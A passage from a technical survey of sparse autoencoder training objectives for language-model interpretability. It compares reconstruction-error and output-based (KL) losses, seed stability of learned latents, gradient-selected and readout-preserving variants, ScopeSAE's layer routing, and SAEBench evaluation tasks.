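Here a₁ and a₂ are the same for all latents, and only the amounts sᵢ and tᵢ differ. For a 65,536-latent SAE on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, the decoder has about 151 million weights and the adapter has about 136,000, less than 0.1% as many. The adapter cannot redesign each latent separately, so much of the extra cross-entropy must come from something that many latents share.

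Another adapter left the SAE unchanged and corrected its output, replacing the reconstruction x̂ with x̂ + UVx̂, where U and V are thin matrices. This gave about 60% of the benefit of full fine-tuning, as did a small feedforward network in the same position. Both adapters act after the decoder, so they cannot change which latents are active or how strongly. More than half of the benefit therefore came from changing the reconstruction that a given set of active latents produces.

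The benefits of these methods overlapped, and an adapter trained on top of a fine-tuned SAE gave little further improvement. Karvonen concludes that MSE-trained SAEs share a source of error that is easy to correct. For the linear adapter, though, the overlap is almost guaranteed, because multiplying the decoder by I + UV has the same effect as adding the adapter, and full fine-tuning can already make that change. The overlap with the feedforward network and with adapters in the language model is better evidence, because fine-tuning the SAE cannot reproduce those changes exactly. These results do not show what causes the error, and 50% to 80% of the original cross-entropy increase remained after fine-tuning.

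A result for an unusual kind of SAE also suggests that the decoder matters most. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, choosing for each token the layer that mattered most to the prediction. They then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on squared error plus KL. The KL score fell from 495 to 98, while each activation still produced the same latent values. An ordinary TopK SAE scored 109 on the same scale.

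Fine-tuning lowered the KL but made the next-token predictions worse in this case. Before fine-tuning, inserting the SAE's reconstruction lowered the cross-entropy by 0.20 nats, so the model predicted the text better with the SAE than without it. After fine-tuning, inserting the reconstruction raised the cross-entropy by 0.07 nats. The output objective trains an SAE to match the original model, including its mistakes, so it can remove an accidental improvement.

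### Why fine-tuning might keep the original solution

An argument from the dynamics of gradient descent suggests that a fine-tuned SAE should stay close to its MSE solution wherever the output is insensitive. For small errors, the output objective is ½δᵀGδ, where δ is the reconstruction error and G the output-sensitivity matrix. If gradient descent could adjust the error directly, in very small steps, the error would follow

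dδ/dt = −Gδ

The error along a direction with sensitivity g would shrink as exp(−gt), where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table shows the fraction of the starting error that remains along two directions at t = 5. The activation objective, taken as ½δᵀδ, weights both directions equally.

| Sensitivity of the direction | Remaining error, output objective | Remaining error, activation objective |
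|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Training on the output objective would take 100 times as long to reduce the first error to 0.007. An SAE fine-tuned after MSE training starts with a small error in that direction, and the error should stay small. An SAE trained from random weights starts with a large error there, and most of it would remain. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding that training with KL alone depends on the random seed.

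Karvonen's results contradict the simplest version of this argument. In one test, Karvonen fine-tuned the same SAE on KL alone. The final cross-entropy was virtually the same as when the loss included both KL and squared error, but the squared error was much worse. If errors in sensitive directions had shrunk while errors in insensitive directions stayed the same, the squared error should have fallen.

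The likely reason is that training changes weights, not errors. On a single token, the gradients for a latent's decoder direction dᵢ and encoder row eᵢ are

decoder: zᵢGδ

encoder: (dᵢᵀGδ)x, if the latent is active

The decoder's gradient is small in directions that have little effect on the output, as the argument requires, but the encoder's gradient can still move the reconstruction in those directions, because it changes the latent's value and so shifts the reconstruction along the whole of dᵢ. In a TopK SAE, a latent that improves the predictions can also displace another from the active set that represents something not needed for the predictions. The squared error then rises even if every decoder direction stays the same.

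Adam, the optimiser researchers usually use to train SAEs, weakens the argument further because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If an insensitive direction lined up with a single entry of the activation, Adam would move the corresponding weights about as fast as any others. But sensitive and insensitive directions normally mix many entries, so Adam removes only part of the difference in speed.

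Karvonen also measured the cosine similarity between each SAE's weights before and after fine-tuning on both errors. Decoder weights changed more than encoder weights in the TopK SAEs of both widths and in the wider ReLU SAE, but the encoder changed more in the ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents. The larger decoder changes fit the finding that correcting the reconstruction gives most of the benefit.

However, these similarities cannot confirm the argument about insensitive directions, because they measure how much the weights turned, not whether they turned towards directions that affect the output. The squared error in the loss would also keep the SAE near its original solution in every direction, whatever the effect of KL. Fine-tuning with both terms should therefore keep much of the MSE solution. The large rise in squared error under KL alone shows that some of that solution is lost without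 the squared-error term.

Karvonen did not directly compare the fine-tuned latents with those from end-to-end training, but suspects that they differ, because the two kinds of SAE scored quite differently on interpretability benchmarks despite similar cross-entropy.

### How much latents differ under a single objective

A difference between the latents of an MSE-trained and a KL-trained SAE means little unless we know how much the latents of two MSE-trained SAEs differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs on squared error with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched latents between SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of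 at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained from different seeds on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Adding more seeds slowly increased the share of latents with a match, but with nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

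Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict with 86.5% accuracy where the latent was active. Its cosine similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A latent can therefore have a clear meaning even if not every training run finds it.

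If two MSE-trained SAEs share 40% of their latents, a 40% overlap between an MSE-trained and a KL-trained SAE is no evidence that the objective matters. If the two SAEs being compared have the same seed, some of their overlap may come from starting with the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope used the same seed, and they suggest this helps explain earlier reports of matching latents in neighbouring layers.

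The baseline also depends heavily on the sparsity mechanism. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared several mechanisms on layer 7 of GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%.

| Sparsity mechanism | L0 | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
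|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The MSE-trained SAEs of Braun and colleagues used an L1 penalty, the most stable of these designs. Their KL-trained SAEs used the same penalty, so it does not explain the difference in seed stability. But the difference might be smaller with TopK, which Karvonen used, as did Chen and colleagues, because MSE-trained TopK SAEs are less stable to begin with.

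### Reconstruction settles before the latents do

Longer training removes some of the disagreement between seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and compared them at several points during training. They labelled a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and they excluded the rest. With a k of 64, the stable share of the labelled latents rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

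Agreement was much lower when more latents were active at once (a larger k). After a billion tokens, 64% of all latents were stable at k = 64, but only 3.4% at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 were dead or rarely active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, also found less agreement between seeds as k increased. A larger k has the opposite effect on predictions, bringing MSE training closer to end-to-end training.

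The latents can keep changing long after the reconstruction loss has levelled off. In Liu's study of a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, the loss levelled off by epoch 20, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The average similarity between the decoder directions of different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, reaching 0.73. Two random dictionaries of that size would score about 0.30, because with so many directions some will be close by chance.

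*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but it took still more training for the latents to match in when they were active and what they did.

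A high similarity can also be temporary. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, the similarity between seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below the level without restarts. Comparing two objectives at a single point in training could therefore show a temporary effect of the training procedure instead of a lasting difference between the dictionaries.

These studies all used squared error. If the dynamics argument is even partly right, latents trained on KL alone should take longer to become reproducible, because the gradient in insensitive directions is so small. Karvonen also fine-tuned for only 25 million tokens, compared with the hundreds of millions over which Lim and colleagues saw dictionaries from different seeds become more alike. Such short fine-tuning can correct the predictions, but it leaves little time for the dictionary to become more reproducible.

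Longer training may never remove all the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues extended the training of TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early, then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly.

### Equal loss with different latents

Some disagreement can persist because very different dictionaries can have the same loss. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed SAEs trained on squared error, assuming that activations are sums of true features so rare that they mostly appear one at a time. The loss, in their approximation, is zero exactly when the SAE reproduces each feature's direction on its own:

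wᵈ = D σ(E wᵈ) for every feature d

If the SAE has more latents than there are features, many encoders and decoders satisfy these equations. One solution has a latent for each true feature, but in others no latent points along any true feature. In a synthetic example with four features, the encoder directions matched none of the features, and the decoder directions rotated to compensate, so the loss was still close to zero.

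Training can also get stuck before the loss reaches zero. Tang and colleagues show that squared error has many spurious partial minima, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss, although a better solution exists. Their simplest case has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, with at most one active at a time. The first latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the second is dead. The squared error is ½ for each feature, or 1 in total. Two live latents could reduce it to zero, but the dead one receives no gradient.

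The single live latent has the same total squared error whichever direction it points between the two features. Suppose it reads and writes along (cos θ, sin θ). At θ = 0 it reconstructs the first feature perfectly and misses the second, for a total error of 1. At 45 degrees it half-reconstructs both, and the total is again 1, as it is at every other angle between the features. The starting weights therefore determine which of these latents training finds.

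The output objective would distinguish between them. If the sensitivities along the two features are 1 and 0.01, the error weighted by sensitivity is

sin²θ + 0.01 cos²θ

The weighted error is 0.505 at θ = 45 degrees and 0.01 at θ = 0. Fine-tuning on the output could turn the latent towards the sensitive feature and cut the weighted error by a factor of about 50 without changing the squared error. This is one way an MSE-trained SAE could have an output error that is easy to correct. But turning the latent by 45 degrees can change what it represents, even though the squared error stays the same.

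More training on the output would not revive the dead latent, because a latent receives a gradient from the KL only when it is active. Escaping this kind of minimum takes a different intervention. Tang and colleagues restarted dead latents partway through training an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and reached a lower final loss than without restarts.

The theory shows that such solutions exist but does not establish how often training reaches them. On a synthetic benchmark with 1,000 known features, the TopK SAEs that Tang and colleagues trained recovered 85% of the features almost exactly. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered none, although the same design was the most stable between seeds on GPT-2. The ReLU SAEs' best matches were so poor that the training settings may be the cause. Even so, agreement between seeds does not prove that the latents are correct.

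Delisle and Tan found that GPT-2 SAEs trained with different seeds split the direction of the massive activations among their latents differently. To test whether the starting point mattered, they began training with one latent already pointing along that direction. Among the 50 latents with the largest effect on predictions, the share with a match in another run rose from 5.5% to 68%, and the typical number of latents that each covered part of the direction fell from 65 to 1.

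However, the new starting point made the SAE slightly worse at its own task, raising the unexplained share of the variance outside the main direction from 14.9% to 16.5%. Both solutions persisted through 20,000 training steps, so gradient descent did not move from the more reproducible one to the one with the lower error. A fine-tuned SAE may likewise keep features of its MSE solution because it started there, rather than because the combined loss requires them.

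### Different latents in the same subspace

SAEs whose latents do not match may still span the same subspace. Whole dictionaries nearly always do. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents almost certainly spans all of them. Comparing subspaces is therefore only informative for smaller groups of latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues made such a comparison with 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds. They found the directions along which the unstable latents of one SAE varied most. These directions described the unstable latents of the other SAEs nearly as well as those of the first. The SAEs had apparently learned different latents within a shared region of activation space.

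The region is large, though. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents occupied 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions (about 450 to 500), compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of the squared length of an average vector, so some overlap between seeds is unsurprising. The agreement is most informative for the few leading directions, because a random subspace with equally few dimensions would mostly miss them.

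Gerasimov and colleagues used a synthetic test to show how such instability can arise. They built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. Latents for the features in the plane matched a latent in another SAE only about a quarter of the time, although different SAEs found similar subspaces for these features. This mechanism may explain some of the instability in real models, but the test does not show that it explains all of it.

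However, Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours in the same dictionary were the most stable. They had expected these latents to be the least stable, because a crowded region should offer many equally good choices of direction. The result could be because near matches are more likely to occur by chance in a crowded region, but matched latents were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. The next-best matches had correlations of 0.03 or less.

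The unstable latents also matter less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents and, because unstable latents are less active, four times as many unstable ones. Removing the unstable ones raised the cross-entropy much less. Two SAEs can therefore disagree about many latents and still preserve the predictions about equally well.

Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the latents most likely to recur in other runs. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, but the training also made some of its latents less likely to recur. Further training can therefore move an SAE away from the latents that different runs share, even when the objective is unchanged.

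## Objectives that lie between the two

Training can take account of the model's predictions without using KL as its loss. Downstream reconstruction does so by penalising errors in later layers. Three other methods keep a squared error on activations. Gradient SAEs change which latents are active on each token, decoder-preserving SAEs add a penalty for losing information that a linear probe could recover, and ScopeSAE changes which activations the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct.

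### Gradient SAEs: choosing latents by their influence

An ordinary TopK SAE keeps the latents with the largest values, whether or not they affect the output. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) measured how much random changes to GPT-2's activations altered the cross-entropy. The length of a change correlated only weakly with its effect, which could vary by three orders of magnitude depending on direction. A gradient-based estimate predicted the effect much better, especially for small changes and in later layers.

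Their gradient SAE uses this estimate to select latents. One training step works as follows:

1. The language model processes the text, and backpropagation from its cross-entropy gives the gradient g at the SAE's layer.
2. The encoder computes a value zᵢ for every latent as usual.
3. Each latent gets the score zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢᵀg|), where dᵢ is its decoder direction and β sets the weight of the gradient.
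4. The SAE keeps the k latents with the highest scores, at their original values zᵢ, and sets the rest to zero.
5. The decoder reconstructs the activation, and training reduces the squared error.

The loss contains no output term, but the selection rule also affects what the encoder and decoder learn, because a latent receives no gradient on tokens where the rule sets it to zero.

The product zᵢ|dᵢᵀg| estimates how much the cross-entropy would change without latent i. Suppose three latents compete, k is 2, and β is 10⁵, the value Olmo and colleagues used.

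| Latent | Value z | Size of dᵀg | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 |
| B | 4 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 |
| C | 2 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 14 |

An ordinary TopK SAE keeps A and B, while the gradient SAE keeps A and C, even though C has the smallest value. If the three directions are perpendicular and their values exact, leaving out B instead of C raises the squared error from 4 to 16. However, leaving out B reduces the estimated change in cross-entropy from 12 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵.

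The selection rule is closely related to the output-sensitivity matrix G. If the next token were drawn from the model's own predictions, and ignoring effects on later tokens, (dᵢᵀg)² would average dᵢᵀGdᵢ. Then (zᵢdᵢᵀg)² would average twice the second-order estimate of the KL divergence from removing the latent. A gradient SAE therefore ranks latents partly by a rough estimate of their importance to the output objective. The estimate is noisy because it uses only one next token.

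Olmo and colleagues trained SAEs with 15,360 latents at layer 7 of GPT-2 small on about 14 million tokens, far fewer than most of the experiments described so far used. Gradient SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs and raised cross-entropy slightly less, particularly when more latents were active. The advantage grew with dictionary size and appeared in larger versions of GPT-2. With 32 active latents, 34% of the gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for a KL-trained SAE. These shares are high partly because the researchers counted a latent as dead after only five inactive batches.

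The choice of latents also changed the dictionary. Olmo and colleagues measured the average size of the gradient along the directions of latents with and without close neighbours in the dictionary. It was 38% larger for latents with close neighbours in the gradient SAE and 54% larger in the KL-trained SAE, but only 8% larger in the TopK SAE. Each sample had just 30 latents, but the results suggest that selecting latents by gradient moves a dictionary some way towards the directions that the output objective favours, even when the loss is squared error.

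In a steering test, the researchers added each latent's direction to the activation and measured the probability of the tokens whose unembedding rows best matched that direction. On average, those tokens gained more than five times as much probability with gradient SAE latents as with TopK latents, and other tokens gained less. The most influential latents of the two SAEs had similar effects, but the gradient SAE had fewer latents with almost no effect. This test favours latents that act directly on the logits, because one that works through later layers may raise the probability of quite different tokens. Three human raters found the latents of gradient and TopK SAEs about equally interpretable, and those of KL-trained SAEs slightly less so.

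Very large values of β made the reconstruction and the predictions worse, so the gradient cannot replace the latent's value as a criterion. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and Olmo and colleagues note that a model may be insensitive to those and still react strongly to larger ones. The gradient also depends on the next token in the text, so the same activation can have different active latents in different texts. At the end of a prompt, there is no next token from which to compute the gradient.

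A later method, from Martin-Linares and Ling's *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), uses the gradient between training runs instead of on each token. They start from a Matryoshka SAE, whose nested dictionaries must each reconstruct the activation on their own. After each run, they score the latents in the smallest dictionary by gradient times value and keep the fewest that account for 90% of the total. They then freeze the encoder directions of these latents, reset everything else, and train again on squared error. After seven cycles on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents had survived both of the last two selections.

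A new SAE trained with these 197 directions kept using them, while one given 197 random directions almost stopped using those. Latents chosen for their influence on the output were therefore also useful for reconstruction. This is only weak evidence that the two objectives agree, because the latents came from SAEs trained on reconstruction. Latents chosen by value alone would have been a more informative comparison than random directions.

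### Decoder-preserving SAEs: keeping information readable

Researchers often train a linear probe to predict some property of the text from a model's activations. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) trains SAEs so that probes fitted to the reconstructions make nearly the same predictions as probes fitted to the original activations.

Let the rows of a matrix X be the activations at n tokens. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights, then predicts any list y of n target values as Ky, where

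K = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The matrix K thus describes every possible linear readout from these activations at once. In each training step, the SAE reconstructs a group of activations, and the same formula applied to the reconstructions gives a second matrix K̂. The method draws random target lists, collects them in a matrix Y and computes the readout distortion

‖(K − K̂)Y‖² / ‖KY‖²

The loss is the normalised squared error plus γ times this distortion, and BatchTopK keeps the latents sparse. With random targets, training uses neither labels nor the later layers of the language model. The only downstream use that training accounts for is a probe someone might fit later.

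To see how this loss differs from squared error, suppose the only constraint is the number of directions that a reconstruction can contain. Leaving out a direction with variance v adds v to the squared error but adds (v/(v + λ))² to the readout distortion, an amount that never exceeds 1. In the earlier example with room for one direction, the variances were 9 and 1. With λ = 1, leaving out these directions adds 0.81 and 0.25 to the distortion, so the high-variance direction has less relative weight than under squared error, but the order stays the same. Minimizing the readout loss would therefore keep the first direction, as minimizing MSE does, even though keeping the second is better under the output objective.

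Targets that depend more on the second direction can reverse the order. In this case, they do so when they give the second direction more than 3.24 times the weight of the first. Deshpande tested such targets on synthetic data and found 25% less distortion for the chosen family of targets than with MSE training, with no increase in squared error.

For GPT-2 small, Deshpande used random targets and trained SAEs on the residual stream after block 8, with 16,384 latents and a target of 32 active per token. Deshpande used short preliminary runs to choose γ, taking the smallest weight that cut distortion by at least 10% while keeping the squared error within 1% of that from MSE training. Deshpande then trained three pairs of SAEs on 100 million tokens each. Both SAEs in a pair started from the same weights and trained on the same text, but only one used the readout loss.

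The new loss lowered readout distortion on held-out text by 10.6%, 11.4% and 10.8%, and also lowered squared error very slightly. Autoencoders with nearly the same squared error can therefore differ in which information they preserve. The size of the reduction partly reflects the 10% threshold used to choose γ. In other runs, a weight eight times as large cut distortion by about 24% but raised squared error by about 7%. About two-thirds of random targets became noticeably easier to recover, but 9% to 10% became harder.

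Probes that read only a few latents did not show these gains. Deshpande trained one matched pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M and tested probes limited to five latents on 60 families of labelled concepts. AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.004 lower with the readout loss (95% interval 0.001 to 0.007 lower). Probes using the whole reconstruction or all the latents scored about the same for both SAEs. The readout loss does nothing to concentrate a concept in a few latents, so it can preserve information without making individual latents more useful. One pair is too few to show that the small drop in AUROC is general.

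### Why refitted readouts differ from frozen layers

A refitted readout can adapt to changes in the activation that would disrupt the model's computation. Suppose an SAE swapped the two coordinates of every activation, so that (3, 1) became (1, 3). A new readout could swap them back, so the readout distortion would be zero. But a frozen layer that subtracts the second coordinate from the first would compute −2 instead of 2.

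Deshpande proves that the distortion is zero exactly when a single rotation or reflection maps the original activation of every token in the group to its reconstruction. The squared error is therefore essential to the loss, because it keeps the reconstruction in the coordinates that the later layers use. In the example, the swap would give a squared error of 8.

Frozen layers can also ignore information that a readout would recover. At layer 10 of GPT-2 small, MSE-trained SAEs preserved a direction that the model barely used at most tokens. The output objective favors discarding such a direction, but a readout loss with random targets does not, because someone might fit a probe to it. Decoder-preserving SAEs protect information whether or not the model uses it, so in this respect they are not really halfway between the activation and output objectives.

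The effect on the model's own predictions was accordingly small. When Deshpande inserted the GPT-2 SAEs into the frozen model, the KL on web text was 1.0%, 2.6% and 2.2% lower with the readout loss than without it. KL+MSE fine-tuning improved predictions much more in Karvonen's tests.

The readout loss improved readouts and lowered average KL, but it made the model worse at indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The original model was correct on 99.7% of 2,048 prompts. In all three pairs, accuracy with the readout loss was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with MSE alone.

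### ScopeSAE: choosing the layer for each token

ScopeSAE, by Zeng and colleagues, counts every direction of an error equally, as ordinary MSE training does. Its information about the output comes from the choice of activation to reconstruct. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model processes the text, and backpropagation from the log-probability of a target token, normally the true next token, gives a gradient g at each layer from 3 to 11.
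2. Each layer's score is gᵀh, where h is its activation. To first order, this is how far the log-probability would fall if zeros replaced the activation.
3. The layer with the highest score supplies the activation for that token.
4. A single TopK SAE, shared by all the layers, rescales this activation to a standard mean and spread and reconstructs it. Training minimises the squared error relative to the activation's squared length.
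5. In testing, the reconstruction replaces the activation at the chosen layer only, after a return to the original scale.

Zeng and colleagues also normalise each token's scores across layers, but this cannot change which layer has the highest score.

Zeng and colleagues compared ScopeSAE with a TopK SAE at layer 11 and with RouteSAE, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*. RouteSAE also shares one SAE between layers, but it learns which layer to use by minimising reconstruction error. In this comparison it used layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens, so it was effectively a single-layer SAE. The table gives the results with 64 active latents.

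| SAE | Relative squared error | KL as reported | KL per token (nats, approximate) | Change in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | 495 | 0.97 | −0.20 |
| ScopeSAE after KL fine-tuning | not given | 98 | 0.19 | +0.07 |
| TopK | 0.13 | 109 | 0.21 | +0.10 |
| RouteSAE | 0.17 | 83 | 0.16 | +0.11 |

The reported KL values are probably sums over the 512 tokens of a passage, because the KL function that Zeng and colleagues describe averages over passages but not over tokens. The per-token column shows the reported values divided by 512 on that assumption.

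ScopeSAE has higher squared error and KL than the TopK SAE, yet it is the only one that improves the prediction of the text. Its KL is more than four times as high, but the squared errors are only roughly comparable because they come from different layers. ScopeSAE would therefore score poorly on the output objective, which rewards agreement with the original model rather than with the text.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the SAE leaves out. They split its error into a part parallel to the gradient of the log-probability and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the parallel part back to the reconstruction lowered cross-entropy by 0.11 nats, while adding the perpendicular part back raised it by 0.33. They conclude that the sparse bottleneck sharpens the prediction by removing content irrelevant to it.

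The intervention shows that the perpendicular part of the error matters, so calling it irrelevant to the prediction is misleading. A small change perpendicular to the gradient has no first-order effect on the target token's log-probability. The effect of 0.33 nats must therefore come from higher-order terms or from changes at other tokens. The gradient at the original activation captures neither, so it cannot identify which content is irrelevant.

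Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder with a KL loss for 20 million tokens to find the source of the improvement. The improvement disappeared, so they infer that it depended on decoder directions that ScopeSAE had learned from its choice of layers. This is weak evidence, because training towards the original model's predictions would tend to remove an improvement from any source, including an accidental correction of the model's confidence.

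### Whether the true next token explains the improvement

ScopeSAE normally uses the true next token to choose the layer, even in testing, so the choice could reveal information about that token. The SAE receives only the chosen activation, which the model computed from the preceding text. But a choice among nine layers can carry up to ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of information. An improvement of 0.20 nats is well within this limit.

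Zeng and colleagues therefore repeated the whole procedure with the model's own most likely token as the target. They did not use the true next token for layer selection, training or testing. Cross-entropy still fell by 0.206 nats, compared with 0.197 for the original procedure, a difference within the variation between three training seeds. This is convincing evidence that the improvement does not depend on access to the true next token.

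They also trained a separate TopK SAE at every layer and used the true next token only to choose between them. Cross-entropy rose by 0.081 nats. The improvement therefore depends on how ScopeSAE trains its shared dictionary, as well as on using the true next token to choose the layer.

The precise choice of layer seems to matter, though. One variant chose among the three highest-scoring layers by their average scores over many batches, which made the choice less dependent on the individual token. The improvement shrank to only 0.005 nats. Another variant always ended up choosing layer 3, and cross-entropy rose by 0.107 nats.

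Because ScopeSAE's target is the model's own prediction, the most likely explanation is that it makes the model more confident in that prediction. Cross-entropy fell by 0.469 nats on tokens where the model's first choice was correct and rose by 0.167 where it was wrong. These figures imply that the first choice was correct about 59% of the time, which was often enough for cross-entropy to fall overall. Dividing all the logits by a constant below 1 also makes a model more confident, without any SAE. Comparing ScopeSAE with a model adjusted this way would show whether removing parts of the activation contributes anything more.

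The original model also seems to have predicted the test text unusually badly, which left room for improvement. Cross-entropy was 3.78 nats with ScopeSAE inserted, so it must have been about 4.0 without it. Chen and colleagues measured about 2.7 nats for Llama-3.2-1B with an SAE inserted, although on different text and without instruction tuning. On Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, ScopeSAE lowered cross-entropy by 1.15 nats, which would more than triple the geometric mean probability of the correct token. A gain that large from compressing an activation suggests a problem with the baseline predictions. Cross-entropy fell less on two larger models, by 0.29 nats on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.12 on Llama-3.1-8B.

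Training on several layers at once may also explain some of ScopeSAE's other results. It produced 5,319 latents that passed a filter for strong and repeated activity, compared with 2,916 for the TopK SAE. The variant that chose layers by average score produced 5,429, with almost no improvement in cross-entropy. When Shi and colleagues replaced RouteSAE's learned choice of layer with random routing, the KL was higher than for a TopK SAE, but sometimes more latents passed the same kind of filter than with the learned choice. ScopeSAE shows the same combination of more latents and higher KL. Training it on randomly chosen layers would show how much of this depends on relevance to the prediction and how much comes from mixing layers.

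## Interpretability scores and benchmarks under each objective

Preserving the model's predictions with fewer active latents helps interpretability only if people can understand and use those latents. Researchers test this by having language models explain the latents, or by using the latents for tasks such as detecting a concept or editing a fact. Neither objective does consistently better on these tests, and some of the tests are unreliable.

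### Automated explanations of latents

Braun and colleagues compared MSE-trained SAEs with SAEs trained on the combined loss of KL and downstream reconstruction. They drew about 200 random latents from each SAE. For each latent, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation based on five passages on which the latent was most active, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on 20 strongly activating passages. The score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations.

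The researchers compared two pairs of SAEs at each layer, one with similar L0 and one with similar cross-entropy increases. A positive difference in the table favours the combined loss.

| Layer | Matched on | L0, MSE | L0, combined loss | Difference in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | L0 | 18.4 | 17.9 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| 6 | L0 | 42.8 | 36.8 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |
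| 10 | L0 | 74.9 | 70.2 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| 2 | Cross-entropy | 73.5 | 36.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| 6 | Cross-entropy | 69.4 | 36.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| 10 | Cross-entropy | 162.7 | 70.2 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

With similar L0, the two losses gave equally interpretable latents. With similar cross-entropy, the combined loss did better at layers 2 and 6.

At layer 6, both comparisons use the same combined-loss SAE, and only the MSE-trained SAE differs. The MSE-trained SAE scored about 0.11 lower with 69 active latents than with 43. The combined loss therefore seems to help because it preserves predictions with fewer active latents, and latents in sparser SAEs are easier to explain. This is a practical benefit, but it isn't evidence that the output objective finds more understandable latents at a given sparsity. At layer 10, however, halving the number of active latents barely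 changed the score.

Braun and colleagues did not run this test on SAEs trained on KL alone. The latents of those SAEs also changed with the random seed. In the study by Olmo and colleagues, human raters found KL-trained latents slightly less interpretable than those of TopK SAEs. The claim that end-to-end training does not reduce interpretability therefore depends on results from SAEs trained with the combined loss.

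### The SAEBench tasks

SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, scores SAEs on eight measures. Five of them matter most for comparing the objectives:

- Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a labelled concept, such as text in French. It selects the k latents whose average values differ most between examples with and without the concept, then trains a linear classifier on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy.
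- RAVEL tests whether latents can change one fact without disturbing others. The SAE encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a trained mask determines which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The model then completes prompts using the edited activation. The score is high if it places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier for professions, trained on data in which profession and gender always coincide. The classifier can therefore rely on gender. The test sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the accuracy gap to an unbiased classifier this closes.
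- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. It sets the N latents most important to one classifier to zero and measures how much more that classifier's accuracy falls than the others'.
- Feature absorption is a failure in which a general latent has unpredictable gaps. For example, a latent for words starting with S might stay inactive on "snake" because a latent for snakes already includes the first letter. Sparsity encourages this, since one active latent then does the work of two.

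Sparse probing, SCR and TPP need only the SAE and saved activations. They measure how easily someone can find and separate information in the latents, whether or not the model uses it, so there is no direct reason for an output objective to improve them. RAVEL runs the model's later layers, but it tests a narrow set of facts, such as which country a city is in. Such a fact affects the KL loss on ordinary text only when a later prediction depends on it.

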